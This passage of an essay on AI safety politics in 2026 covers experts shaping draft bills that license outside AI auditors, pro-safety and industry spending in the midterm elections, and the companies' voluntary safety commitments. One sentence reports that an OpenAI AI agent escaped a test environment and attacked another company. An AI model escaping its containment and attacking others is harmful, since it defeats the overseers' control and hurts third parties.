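Experts may have the most influence over a bill's details. *On exporting agency to Washington, DC* (ethanelasky, 2026) describes several modest AI safety bills whose wording is still open because few voters follow them. Some drafts would have the government license outside organizations to check AI models. One condition under discussion would admit only for-profit companies, which would exclude METR, a nonprofit with long experience of this work. An expert reading the draft could notice this problem in an afternoon, but a crowd of protesters almost certainly wouldn't.

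But experts have this freedom partly because the subject gets little attention. A large movement would make it harder for Congress to do nothing, but might also bring in party leaders and television hosts who care less about who qualifies as an auditor. If a bill is likely to pass anyway, the community may do better to work quietly on its wording, though good wording won't save a bill that is likely to die in committee.

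### Money in the midterms

Political funds gave the community a way to influence elections without organizing anybody. According to Transformer, by spring 2026 the industry's network, Leading the Future, had reported raising more than $75 million and claimed a total of $140 million. Pro-safety funds had less at first, even with Anthropic's $20 million. In November, Transformer judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that the pro-safety funds had done well and the industry's poorly.

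Money mattered most in this work because it paid for the advertising. Expertise probably helped the funds choose candidates and positions. Public opinion made the spending more effective, because a candidate who promises to regulate AI is agreeing with most voters. But hardly anyone named AI as their most important issue, so the funds showed that donors would punish a politician over it, not that voters would.

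That may be enough to make a candidate cautious, but it ties the community's influence to a few rich donors, many of whom are linked to one AI company. The results are also hard to interpret. Democrats won both houses by wide margins, so a fund that picked Democrats at random would have looked skilful. A fairer test would compare candidates the funds supported with similar candidates of the same party whom they ignored.

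### The companies' promises

In late September 2026, AI companies signed voluntary safety commitments with President Trump. Reuters reported in December, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year.

Much of the content came from the expertise of safety researchers, who had spent years developing tests and arguing for independent checks. Public pressure is the most likely explanation for the timing. The companies signed a few weeks after Coxon's resignation, and in July OpenAI had revealed that one of its AI agents had escaped a test environment and attacked another company.

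The companies also had their own reasons. Global News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) asked what they stood to gain by warning that their products could endanger humanity. They may sincerely want safeguards, and they may also prefer rules they helped write. In July 2023, seven companies made voluntary promises to the Biden White House, including outside testing. No AI safety group could then draw enough people to fill a public square, so promises like these evidently don't require a mass movement.

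Experts can help the task force write its minimum standards on internal controls, which are due by 31 January 2027, and can judge whether audits are done well. Making companies comply is harder. If a company ignores an unfavorable audit, an expert can publish the findings, but only officials can impose a penalty, and a voluntary agreement may not give them that power.
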